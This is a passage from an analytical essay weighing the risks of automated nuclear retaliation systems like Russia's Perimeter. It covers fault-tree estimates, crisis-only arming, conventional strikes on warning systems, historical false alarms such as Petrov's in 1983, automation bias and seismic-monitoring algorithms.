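Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model from the same data. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with a disaster and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. The disaster here is an American or Russian launch in response to a mistaken sign of attack. For that to happen, a serious false alarm must occur, officers must pass it up to the national leader, and the leader must decide to launch. For crises, the tree also includes minor alarms that officers cannot resolve before time runs out. They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for each uncertain number.

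| Assumption | Median yearly probability | Mean | Range containing 90 percent of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The median in the top row is about one mistaken launch in 110 years, but the range runs from one in 5,000 years to one in 14, and the range in the bottom row is wider still. These ranges are more informative than the averages because several inputs are close to guesses. The researchers put the most likely chance of a US-Russian crisis at 2 percent a year, based on one such crisis, over Cuban missiles, in 50 years. They had no case from which to estimate the chance that a leader would launch on a convincing false alarm during a crisis, so they treated every value from zero to 100 percent as equally likely. For calm periods they had one case,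 the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. Including it lowered the average estimate for calm periods from a half to a third.

In this model, replacing the leader with a machine that always launched would therefore roughly double the average risk in a crisis and triple it in calm periods.

Halving the rate of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than half, because Barrett and colleagues infer how well officers filter alarms from the number that have passed harmlessly. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that the filter works. The researchers acknowledge these limits and advise readers to put more weight on ranges and trends than on particular values.

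### Missile warnings as an analogue

A system triggered by detonations would face different false alarms from one triggered by missile launches. Launches are common, so a launch detector has to dismiss harmless events every day. Nuclear explosions are rare, and geese, test flights and space debris do not produce a double flash with a matching ground shock. The American counts are therefore a poor guide to how often a detonation trigger would misfire, but they are evidence that a well-funded warning system can produce several serious alarms within three years, some from causes its designers had not planned for.

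*False Alarms, True Dangers* (Barrett, 2016) includes a fault tree for the Dead Hand. A mistaken launch requires a perceived crisis, a working system that is switched on, a false sign of attack and an operator who lets the launch proceed. A terrorist's nuclear bomb near Moscow or an exploding meteoroid could produce the false sign if communications with the leadership also failed at about the same time. Barrett assigns no probabilities to the branches, but published research supports rough estimates for two of them.

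Barrett cites a 1994 study estimating that about eight meteoroids a year explode worldwide with an energy of at least one kiloton, and about one a year with at least 20 kilotons. Later satellite records suggest that the larger explosions are rarer than this. A circle with a radius of 100 km covers about one part in 16,000 of the Earth's surface. On the 1994 figures, an explosion of at least 20 kilotons would therefore happen within 100 km of Moscow about once in 16,000 years, and one of at least a kiloton about once in 2,000 years. The risk for a trigger near the capital is small, because the system would also have to be armed and out of contact with the leadership, and its sensors would have to register the meteoroid's light as the double flash of a nuclear explosion. Sensors spread across the whole of Russia would be exposed to an explosion of at least 20 kilotons about once in 30 years.

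Nuclear terrorism may matter more than ordinary faults for a detonation trigger, because a terrorist bomb would affect the trigger and many of those faults would not. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, terrorism causes a top-level false alarm about once in 1,700 years, far less often than ordinary faults do. They took the underlying risk from a survey of security experts, which they think probably overstated it. If a system acted on one explosion plus silence, and terrorist bombs met that condition once in 1,700 years, only about 60 percent of the triggers in the running example would be real, even with perfect sensors.

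Yarynich argued, as Barrett also reports, that such a system eases the pressure to launch on warning. The comparison so far has left out this benefit, which could be large. If Russia accounts for half of the 0.9 percent yearly risk in the 2013 model, and the system halved Russia's share, it would prevent about one mistaken launch every 440 years. That is more than twice the benefit of deterring every decapitating attack in the running example. Even with both benefits combined, the system would be worth having only if it activated falsely less than about once in 300 years. The argument also depends on leaders being willing to wait through a convincing alarm because the system could retaliate after an attack, and there is no public evidence that any leader has done so.

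## Switching the system on only in a crisis

A retaliation system that is always on can activate falsely on any day of the year, and no Soviet designer seems to have wanted one. Korobushin said that commanders would turn the Dead Hand on only in a crisis. According to Podvig, the Soviet officials who discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s likewise meant it for a "threatening period". The argument for this has three steps:

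1. While the system is off, it cannot activate falsely.
2. A nuclear attack is likelier in a crisis, so a trigger in a crisis is likelier to be real.
3. Arming the system only in crises therefore removes most of the risk.

The arming decision matters most if no human decision comes after it. In September 2026, journalists reported that Russia had upgraded the bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals, part of the Perimeter system. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reported a claim by one of Perimeter's developers that the modernised system can proceed without a final human decision once commanders have activated it in the relevant mode. But *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) found no sign that the upgrade had changed the basic principles of Russian command. Podvig's reading fits the Soviet documents better, and one developer's statement is weak evidence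 against it. Podvig also objected to headlines about Russia "reactivating" the Dead Hand, because Russia had never taken it out of service, although a system can be in service for decades without anyone arming it.

### How much risk late arming removes

A system that is off cannot order a launch unless the switch fails, so arming it only in a crisis can greatly reduce false triggers. Suppose a government arms its system for one ten-day crisis every ten years, or an average of one day in 365. If the system would trigger falsely once in 100 years when always on, and a false trigger is as likely on a crisis day as on any other, it will now do so about once in 36,500 years. Suppose also that a decapitating attack happens once in 1,000 years, always during a crisis, and that the system detects 90 percent of such attacks. About 97 percent of triggers would then be real, compared with 8 percent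 if the system were always on.

Switching the system on only in a crisis reduces exposure to false activation by less if crises are long. The American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026 lasted about 15 weeks, and Russia's war in Ukraine passed its fourth anniversary that February. A government that kept its system armed for four years in every ten would cut its exposure by a factor of 2.5, compared with 365 if it armed the system for one day a year.

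Late arming also protects a country only if attacks come during crises. If crises take up ten days in ten years, and an attack is 100 times likelier on a crisis day than on an ordinary one, 78 percent of attacks would still come while the system was off. For 95 percent of them to fall within the crises, the daily risk would have to rise about 7,000-fold. Nobody can measure the actual increase, but one that large may be realistic, since few strategists expect a decapitating attack without a preceding crisis.

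### When false triggers become commoner too

The claim that a trigger is more likely to be real in a crisis holds only if false triggers increase by a smaller factor than attacks do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a trigger is real depends only on the ratio of detected attacks to false triggers. If the system detects 9 real attacks for every 100 false triggers in calm times, and both become 100 times as frequent in a crisis, the chance that a given trigger is real is still about 8 percent.

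The table assumes that attacks become 100 times as likely during a ten-day crisis.

| Increase in false triggers | Chance that a trigger is real | Chance of a false activation in the ten days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 in 3,650 |
| 10 times | 47% | 1 in 365 |
| 100 times | 8% | 1 in 37 |
| 1,000 times | 0.9% | About 1 in 4 |

Late arming still prevents some false activations in every row, because a permanent system runs in peacetime as well as during the crisis. With a hundredfold increase, the permanent system would activate falsely about once in 79 years and the crisis-only system about once in 365. That reduction is worthwhile, but once the system is armed, its triggers deserve no more trust than they did in peacetime.

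Late arming does better if attacks are much more concentrated in crises than false triggers are. If attacks became 7,000 times as likely in a crisis and false triggers only 100 times as likely, about 86 percent of triggers would come from real attacks.

Many events that can mimic a nuclear attack, such as meteors, lightning and earthquakes, are no more common during a war. A hundredfold increase in false triggers is still plausible, because a trigger condition needs several readings at once. If false ground shocks and lost links each become ten times as common, they will coincide by chance 100 times as often. War also produces them together, since a single conventional missile that hits a command bunker can shake the ground, raise the air pressure and cut the line to the capital. Voting rules do not protect against a common cause like this, and switching the system on only in a crisis means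 that it is on when such strikes are most likely.

Conventional weapons do not produce a nuclear double flash, so a rule that required one at several places would be much more resistant to false activation. It would not be immune, because preparing forces for war involves handling nuclear weapons. Podvig describes how, in the early Soviet decades, specialist units would have had to take warheads out of storage, move them and fit them to missiles or aircraft after an order to use them. Bombers would still need much of this work in a crisis, and an accident could happen at any step, although an accidental nuclear explosion remains very unlikely.

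A nuclear explosion in space is another possibility. Edelman (2026) writes in *The Three-Body Problem* that Russia reportedly might detonate a nuclear weapon in space to disable American satellites. Sensors in orbit would correctly report the explosion, and communications could fail soon afterwards, even though no warhead had landed anywhere.

### Strikes on radars, command posts and bomber bases

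Many warning and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which makes them useful targets in a conventional war. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this *entanglement*. His *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) argues that China or Russia would have strong reasons to attack American early-warning equipment in a conventional war, and that even limited strikes could weaken America's ability to watch for a nuclear attack. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes one of Acton's examples. Russia might attack American warning satellites so its conventional missiles could get past missile defences in Europe, but to Americans "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war".

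The United States might do the same to Russia. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) expects that in a war over the Baltic states, where NATO has few troops, the United States would probably strike command and communication sites deep inside Russia to gain time for reinforcements. Acton adds that cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American nuclear command system with less duplication, so each loss would matter more.

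Jamming and cyberattack can cause similar trouble without an explosion. Jamming can block a leader's messages even when every transmitter is intact. Acton warns that a state that finds an intruder in its warning network could mistake espionage for the start of a destructive attack. Staff who found the intruder might disconnect the network, and a system waiting for regular messages would then receive none.

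Ukraine has already attacked parts of Russia's nuclear warning system. On 22 May 2024 it launched drones at a radar site at Armavir, and it soon attacked another at Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang 2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two Armavir radars but showed only signs of fire around the Orsk radar. A Ukrainian intelligence source said the sites monitored Ukrainian forces in the south, but American officials disagreed and told Ukraine they were concerned. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, Acton (2024) thought that attacking the Armavir radar had a modest military benefit because it could probably detect some Ukrainian missiles, but that the Orsk radar was too far away to matter.

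These strikes would not have met a trigger condition that required nuclear explosions, but they would affect such a system indirectly. With a radar out of action, operators lose one way to confirm that no missiles are in the air and that an alarm is therefore false. Acton judged that Russia's warning system had enough redundancy to perform almost as well as before. The greater worry was that Moscow might expect further attacks, or suspect that Washington had ordered these. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator, speculated that the United States had known about the strikes or even directed them.

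Russian doctrine allows nuclear use after a conventional attack on nuclear command systems. Acton considered that response unlikely, but thought Russia might put its nuclear forces on higher alert to deter more strikes. A government could arm an automated system for the same purpose. The system would then be on while conventional attacks were producing false readings, even though a nuclear attack was perhaps no more likely than before.

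On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's nuclear-capable bombers with 117 small drones, which its agents had smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks near five air bases, according to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* puts two of the bases more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. Ukraine reported hitting 41 aircraft, while analysts at Jane's, a defence publisher, confirmed at least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged. According to Ukrainian assessments cited in *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, the aircraft included some that Russia used for nuclear command and control.

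Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Mark Massa, writing for the Atlantic Council that month, concluded that analysts exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation from conventional attacks. Russia had lowered its stated threshold for nuclear use the previous year, and this kind of attack should have crossed it. Massa allowed that a government might still use nuclear weapons if it stood to lose a large part of its arsenal.

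This is good evidence that governments can absorb such attacks. It is much weaker evidence about automated systems, because officials in Moscow could find out that small drones had done the damage and take that into account. The drones' explosive charges were also far too small to resemble nuclear warheads on a pressure sensor or seismometer, so a well-designed detonation trigger should have ignored them. It should also ignore an ammunition depot exploding after a drone strike, though that is a harder test. The automatic clause in North Korea's 2022 law would be much easier to trigger, because it requires only an attack that endangers the command system.

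### Leaders killed by conventional weapons

Losing the leadership used to be good supporting evidence of a nuclear attack, because few other weapons could reach a well-protected leader. That has changed. American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first hour of the war that began on 28 February 2026, by striking a meeting of senior officials in Tehran. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) lists others killed that day, including the defence minister, the chief of the armed forces, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and the official who coordinated the security forces from Khamenei's office. Two of these four had replaced officials who died in Israel's 12-day war against Iran in June 2025.

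Iran has no nuclear weapons, so these killings did not test any retaliation system. But they would have met a trigger condition that required the loss of the national leadership, even though there was no nuclear explosion. They also show how hard it is to establish who has survived. Khamenei's son Mojtaba survived, reportedly injured, and succeeded him, but had still not appeared in public by mid-June. Ali Shamkhani, a senior adviser, was wrongly reported dead in the 2025 war, reappeared, and then died in the 2026 war. Some people survived even in the building that the first strike hit. *Araghchi recounts Israeli and US strike that killed former Supreme Leader* (i24NEWS, 2026) gives foreign minister Abbas Araghchi's account of three explosions and his escape through the rubble with another official.

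Iran replaced its dead leaders quickly and kept fighting until the two sides agreed to stop. A timer set to a few minutes, or even hours, could have expired before a successor took charge.

Bunkers offer less protection than they did. In *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Nuclear Retaliation System*, an article in the Russian government newspaper, Yesina (2026) quotes the Norwegian intelligence lecturer Tom Røseth, who links the work at Kosvinsky Kamen to American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Building supplies went to the site between 2018 and 2024, and the United States first dropped those bombs on Iran in 2025, so the dates do not quite fit, though Russia may still have been preparing for that kind of weapon.

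The usual answer is to keep leaders moving. Edelman expects an enemy attempting nuclear decapitation to destroy America's fixed alternative command posts, because it knows where they are, and recommends spending more on airborne ones. This should help leaders survive, but it also makes silence more common, because leaders who are moving or hiding are more often out of contact.

### Checks that people drop under pressure

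Commanders in a crisis want warnings faster, and some rules let them remove safeguards to save time. For example, the American instruction that Hayes analyses lets a site commander drop the second of the two actions needed to release a missile warning. That second action might be entering the release command again. The rule covers warning messages, not weapons, and dates from 2011, so the military may have replaced it since.

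If an operator enters the command by accident once in 1,000 opportunities, and a second slip is just as unlikely, no longer requiring a second entry makes accidental reports 1,000 times as common. It doesn't affect reports from operators who mistake a test signal for a missile, because they would enter the command twice anyway.

The need for speed may justify shortening procedures when troops are under missile attack, but designers of a retaliation system should take this as a warning that its staff may do the same in a crisis. Engineers would set the trigger condition in peacetime, using recorded error rates for the sensors and their operators. If staff later shorten the procedures, those error rates no longer apply to the armed system.

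Under the same instruction, staff call a voice conference when sensors detect a launch and poll the users one by one. If somebody does not answer, the caller says "Nothing Heard", carries on with the list and normally tries to reach that person by another line. The instruction tells staff to expect no reply from some users, "particularly during real world events", because those users may have more urgent things to do. A rule that treats silence as a sign of death does not allow for that possibility.

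### Who switches the system off

Leaders would arm the system in response to warnings, and if a warning was false, its cause might still be present once the system was on. The solar storm of May 1967 made American radars appear to be jammed and also weakened radio links to bombers. A government that armed its system because of the apparent jamming would have done so while the same storm was disrupting its communications.

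Disarming the system is harder to arrange than arming it. If only the president can disarm it, a president who is alive but cut off, as Gorbachev was in 1991, cannot send the order, and the resulting silence counts towards the trigger condition.

Giving several officials the power to disarm the system would help if they were in different places, but it would not have helped if they had all been at Khamenei's meeting. It would also let any one of them cancel retaliation even if the others objected, which could weaken deterrence. The Soviet defence minister's part in the 1991 coup shows that such officials do not always act together.

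A third possibility is an expiry time, with the system switching itself off after 12 hours unless the leaders renewed the order. Prolonged silence without nuclear explosions would then disarm the system. If contact failed at a random moment, the system would stay armed for another six hours on average. The drawback is that an enemy might kill the leaders with conventional weapons and launch a nuclear attack a day later, when the system was off. But in the case that Soviet designers feared most, nuclear warheads would kill the leaders in the opening minutes, so a 12-hour limit would rarely prevent retaliation.

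Expiry therefore looks like the best of these arrangements, although it can't prevent a false activation within the 12 hours. It also depends on leaders being willing to let the order lapse. Crises seldom have a clear end, and a president who disarmed too early would leave the country exposed to the attack the system was supposed to deter. Renewing the order for one more day would often seem the cautious choice.

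### Whether arming gives leaders time

Defenders of late arming have a good reply to these objections. Yarynich argued that leaders are under less pressure to launch on warning if they know the system can retaliate later. This gives them more time, which is most useful in a crisis, when they are most likely to believe a false warning.

A rough calculation shows when the reply succeeds. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, a leader in a crisis launches on a convincing false warning 50 percent of the time on average, which is a guess. Suppose that an armed system reduces this to 25 percent. Over a ten-day crisis, the system then prevents more mistaken launches than it causes if

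0.25 × *w* > *f*

where *w* is the chance of a convincing false warning and *f* is the chance of a false activation.

If false triggers are no more common than in peacetime, *f* is 1 in 3,650, and *w* has to exceed only about 0.1 percent. Marsh's rough figure of one serious American false alarm a year gives a 2.7 percent chance of one in ten days, so arming the system would be well worth it, even if few of those alarms were convincing. If false triggers become 100 times as common, *w* has to exceed 11 percent, which is four times the American figure. A crisis could raise the American figure that far, but nobody knows whether it would.

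Most of this benefit does not depend on automation. Leaders can also wait if they trust officers in a well-protected reserve post to retaliate after the leaders are killed, or if enough submarines and mobile missiles would survive an attack. Podvig calls a command system that can survive an attack a normal and even essential part of running nuclear forces. On the best-supported reading, Perimeter is such a system and has a human crew. An automatic trigger adds something only if the crew would be dead or would refuse to launch. In a conventional war, a crew might refuse because it realised that something other than a nuclear attack had damaged the radars and cut the telephone lines.

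## How people recognised false alarms, and whether a machine could

Missile-warning systems have falsely reported attacks several times, and each time people decided that the report was wrong. Advocates of human control often cite these cases as evidence that a machine would have started a war. The strength of that evidence depends on what knowledge people used that was not built into the equipment, and on whether an engineer could have turned that knowledge into a rule beforehand.

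None of the alarms involved a nuclear explosion, so none would have met a trigger condition that required one. They are still the best record of how people judge a machine's report of a nuclear attack when they have only minutes.

### The Moon, training data and a faulty chip

On 5 October 1960, the new radar at Thule picked up the rising Moon and reported a large missile attack to the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs. By common accounts, it gave the attack a certainty of 99.9 percent. A radar measures distance by timing echoes, which take about three-hundredths of a second to return from a missile 4,800 km away and about 2.6 seconds from the Moon. The computer had no provision for such late echoes and matched them to more recent pulses, which made the Moon look close.

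Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, one of the most likely targets. Astronomers can predict moonrise to the minute, so engineers could have written a rule to reject echoes from the Moon, and afterwards they did. Hardly anyone would have thought in advance to write a rule about Khrushchev's travels, and it would have helped only while he was in New York.

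Training data caused several later alarms. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East was showing it to a senior party official. According to Podvig, the commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling higher headquarters. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every command centre above the site, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979, a Soviet system processed an American missile's path, stored for calibration, as a real launch.

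The United States had the same problem on 9 November 1979, when a test scenario got into NORAD's live computers. Screens there, at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off, along with the president's airborne command post, which did not have the president aboard. Officers then learned from the radar sites that no missiles were coming. The Air Force later built a separate facility for tests. But keeping tests off live computers still depends on staff following the rules, and the Soviet commander in 1978 had broken the procedure for notifying superiors.

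In June 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD twice produced false reports of missiles. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing without a pattern, different command posts had different figures, and the sensors had detected no missiles. A standard check for corrupted messages would have caught the fault, and engineers added one afterwards.

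The officers may have been worryingly slow to suspect a false alarm. By a well-known account, William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with a report of 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no attack. The date is uncertain, but the hour and the number fit the alarm caused by the faulty chip better than the 1979 alarm, which happened in the daytime.

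### An alert order that almost nobody obeyed

In the mid-1970s, a technical malfunction triggered an automatic order for the command centres of the Soviet missile forces to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one of about thirty centres obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

Thirty computers programmed to follow that procedure would all have gone on alert. A designer could have programmed them to confirm the order over a second channel first, but in a real attack the second channel might not be working. The order only raised the level of readiness, so obeying it would not have launched anything.

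Supporters of automation could also cite this incident. If 29 of 30 command centres ignore an order that arrives through the proper channel, a government may reasonably wonder how many would ignore a genuine one. The officers would presumably have been more likely to believe the order in a crisis, but nobody can say by how much.

### September 1983 and January 1995

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had formally entered service only nine months earlier reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a siren, a large red screen that flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and a computer that gave the alarm its highest level of confidence.

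Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had the equipment and software checked, and the crew found no fault. But the satellite's visual images did not confirm any launches. He also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, that the United States would not attack with only a handful of missiles, and that the new system was unreliable. He reported the alert as false. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

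Engineers could have written most of Petrov's reasons into a program. It could have required visual confirmation, given less weight to an unproven satellite, and assumed that surprise attacks are rare. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. A program that weighed the harm from each possible error would not have launched at those odds either, provided its designers had judged starting a nuclear war by mistake to be worse than failing to retaliate.

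Petrov's reasoning from the small number of missiles is less safe as a permanent rule. It was sensible on the night, but a machine that always applied it would ignore a small first strike on the capital, which is one of the attacks an automated retaliation system is meant to answer. Petrov could weigh it alongside other considerations and drop it if the radars later detected something.

A Norwegian research rocket caused the alarm of 25 January 1995. Scientists launched the Black Brant XII towards the North Pole, and it rose to about 1,500 km, in view of the Russian radar at Olenegorsk. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the same site. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. A program could easily compare each launch with a list of announced ones, but it would have needed that notice to recognise this one.

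### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Podvig thinks that the standard accounts of two false alarms exaggerate the danger. In those accounts, Petrov saved the world in 1983, and President Boris Yeltsin opened the nuclear suitcase in 1995 with minutes to decide.

The 1983 alarm apparently went automatically all the way up to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly. Petrov's assessment reached them after the alarm and helped, but it was not the only barrier. Podvig finds no evidence that higher command centres were ready to accept the alarm as real or that the General Staff considered acting on it. If the leaders had acted, they would have sent the preliminary command and then waited for nuclear explosions that would never have come.

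Yeltsin claimed to have used the suitcase in 1995. But no informed, disinterested source confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the device to him the day after the launch. Here too, the leaders could have sent at most the preliminary command, and no account suggests that they did.

Podvig's argument from procedure is a persuasive reason to think a launch in either year was very unlikely. His argument from missing evidence is weaker, because he also describes documentary evidence on Soviet accidents as "virtually nonexistent". The military did take the 1983 alarm seriously enough to set up a commission that reported to the defence minister.

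If he is right, these cases are poor evidence that one officer's intuition prevented a nuclear war. They do support waiting for explosions before retaliating, which a machine can do as well as a person. But the preliminary command also arms Perimeter. With a fully automatic version, a similar alarm could have left the system armed during a tense autumn until somebody was confident enough to switch it off.

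### The rules that would have worked

| Alarm | A rule that would have caught it | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | Reject echoes from the Moon | Covers one mimic only |
| Soviet alert order, mid-1970s | Confirm the order over a second channel | The channel may fail in a real attack |
| Training data, 1978 and 1979 | Keep test data away from live computers | Depends on staff following it |
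| Faulty chip, 1980 | Reject messages that fail an error check | Does not catch errors made before the message was sent |
| Satellite alarm, 1983 | Require the visual picture or radar to agree | Takes time, and may dismiss a real attack if the second source has failed |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Compare launches with announced ones | Needs the announcement to arrive |

So a rule could have identified each false alarm, and none of the rules needed advanced technology. This weakens the claim that only a human being could have recognised the alarms as false. But each case needed a different rule, and engineers wrote several of the rules only after a false alarm had shown they were needed. The people on duty could work without a list of rules, because they could compare the report with anything they happened to know, including the whereabouts of a foreign leader.

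They also checked the original data, a habit that a designer could have specified in advance. In 1979 and 1980 officers checked the sensor readings, and in 1983 the crew looked at the picture on which the computer had based its warning. A general instruction to check the raw readings would have helped in all three cases. That instruction is harder to follow after nuclear explosions have begun, because some of the sensors will have been destroyed.

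### When people defer to the machine

People sometimes accept an automated system's output over their own judgement or contrary evidence, a tendency called *automation bias*. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the crews had the final decision on whether to fire but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

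In flight simulator experiments, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid tended to miss problems that the aid did not point out. They also followed its advice even when their training suggested that the aircraft might be in danger. A crew in a reserve command post could make this second mistake if a screen displayed a message that the leadership was dead.

The wording on the screen may affect whether an operator recognises a false alarm. Petrov's satellite measured a flash of light, and the computer interpreted it as a "launch" and then a "missile strike". Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a screen reading "flash" would have reduced the risk of automation bias, though the operator would then have had to interpret the flash himself. A retaliation system could similarly show "no message for 12 minutes" instead of "leadership lost".

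People can also mistake a computer's results for independent evidence when those results reflect their own fears. The KGB's VRYAN program compared Soviet and American strength and was meant to show leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that fitted the leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first, and the program's results then reinforced that belief.

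Experience can also make people distrust a machine. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing each make mistakes. Similarly, Podvig thinks Soviet operators dismissed alarms partly because they knew how often the equipment failed.

That protection would shrink as the equipment improved, so fewer false alarms would not guarantee fewer mistaken decisions. As an invented example, suppose a warning system raises 20 false alarms in a decade and its operators believe 5 percent of them, or one. If engineers cut the number to two but the operators then believe half of them, they still believe one false alarm.

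Recent research on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, points towards more deference. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found users spending less and less time checking the results. Users relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Missile officers may behave differently from chatbot users, and training may help, but it did not prevent the Patriot shootings.

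### How often analysts overrule the test-ban network

There are no public data on how well a program would recognise a nuclear attack. The closest measured comparison is the network that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. The network's computers continuously analyse signals from seismic stations around the world to detect real events, and human analysts then check the results.

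The computers make many mistakes. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 587,407 events from the network's first automatic bulletin between October 2013 and November 2023. Only 42 percent were valid when compared with the bulletin that analysts had reviewed. Most of the others were events that had never happened, which the software had assembled from unrelated signals, rather than earthquakes it had mistaken for bombs.

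One reason is that the software considers only the stations that detected something. An analyst also asks which other stations should have detected the event. Cohen and colleagues turned this question into a formula. If π is the probability that a given station would detect an event of that size and place, the score includes

(π for each station that detected it, multiplied together) × (1 − π for each station that did not, multiplied together)

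Suppose three nearby stations each had a 90 percent chance of detecting the event, and none did. The second part is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, so the event probably did not happen. The full score also accounts for how well the arrival times and signal strengths fit.

The researchers tested several programs on a year of data not used for training, setting each to keep 95 percent of the real events. A simple program removed 30 percent of the false events without these scores and 59 percent with them. The best program, which was more complex and also used the raw pattern of detections, removed 72 percent.

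That is a large improvement from the same sensors. But if the test year had the same mix of events as the whole period, a bulletin of 1,000 events would contain 416 real ones and 584 false ones. The best program would keep 395 real events and 165 false ones, so about three in ten of the events it kept would still be false. It would also discard 21 real events.

This method treats silence as evidence, as a retaliation system would, and it works because engineers know how often a healthy station misses an event of a given size. The model also assumes that station outages are unrelated to the event, which is reasonable for earthquakes on the other side of the world but would be wrong in a nuclear attack, because the attack itself would destroy stations.

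### NET-VISA and newer programs

NET-VISA, a program written for the same network, models where seismic events tend to occur, how their waves travel and how likely each station is to detect them. It then searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections together. Its developers reported in 2010 that it missed about half as many events as the existing software and found some that the analysts had missed.

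A later program, SIGVISA, works from the recorded waves instead of a list of detections. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) tested it on the western United States, using more detailed regional records as the reference. SIGVISA outperformed both NET-VISA and the network's final automatic bulletin. About half the events in the bulletin were false by this standard, although a few may have been real events the regional records missed.

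Almost every event in the analysts' bulletin in the test was real, but the bulletin contained only 9 percent of the events in the reference. SIGVISA at its most sensitive found 33 percent, though only 14 percent of the events in its bulletin were real. Most of the events the analysts missed were small, so they had not overlooked large explosions. But a program that learns from the analysts' decisions, as Cohen and colleagues' programs do, will learn to reject some real events too.

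Analysts sometimes have to add larger events as well. *International Data Centre* (2012) used recordings of known earthquakes to search for similar signals among aftershocks, and counted 16 large events that the automatic processing had missed. The smallest events took up at least half of the analysts' working time.

Researchers have since applied the same matching method to the July 2025 earthquakes off Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East. *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025* (2026) reports that, for 20 July, the method reproduced 185 of the 186 events in the final automatic bulletin and proposed new ones. The standard software misses such faint events partly because engineers set its detection threshold high enough to limit false detections, which increase exponentially as the threshold is lowered. An analyst must still review the new events before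 they can enter the official bulletin. According to *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026), even the final automatic bulletin gives analysts only initial hypotheses.

A retaliation system would have an easier task in one respect, because it would need to detect strong shocks at known places in its own country, whereas the treaty network looks for faint ones anywhere on Earth. The retaliation system's rate of imaginary events should therefore be much lower than 58 percent, but it would have no analysts with hours to correct those that remained.

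### What a program can learn from past explosions

Nuclear states have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, several hundred of them in the atmosphere. Engineers can use records of these tests, along with millions of records of lightning and earthquakes, to train a program to distinguish a nuclear flash or ground shock from a natural one. The test records have gaps, especially for airbursts, but they provide real examples for training a program to judge whether a nuclear explosion has happened.

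A machine has no examples of a decapitating nuclear attack to learn from. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on reliable signs of a pre-emptive nuclear strike. People who write rules for a warning program do not know what the signs would be, and a program that learns from data could at best detect that something was unusual, which would also be true during a conventional war, a coup or a solar storm.

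Designers could simulate attacks to generate training examples. The program would then learn the designers' assumptions about which sensors would survive, how quickly communications would fail and what leaders would do. If those assumptions were wrong, more simulated data would only reinforce them.

The objection that machines lack context is weaker against newer AI than against the systems of 2019, when Horowitz and colleagues wrote. Like a machine, Petrov had no data on nuclear attacks, and he reasoned from general knowledge about strategy and the equipment. Current language models can reason in a similar way, and one with access to the news would have known that Khrushchev was in New York. But nobody can measure how often such reasoning would be right about a decapitating attack. The same is true of human officers, but thirty copies of a program would all share the same errors, and thirty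 officers would not.

### Whether AI could reduce both kinds of error

A better program can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms because it extracts more information from the same readings, as the results from the test-ban network show. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) applies this argument to nuclear warning. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect when a sensor starts behaving unusually.

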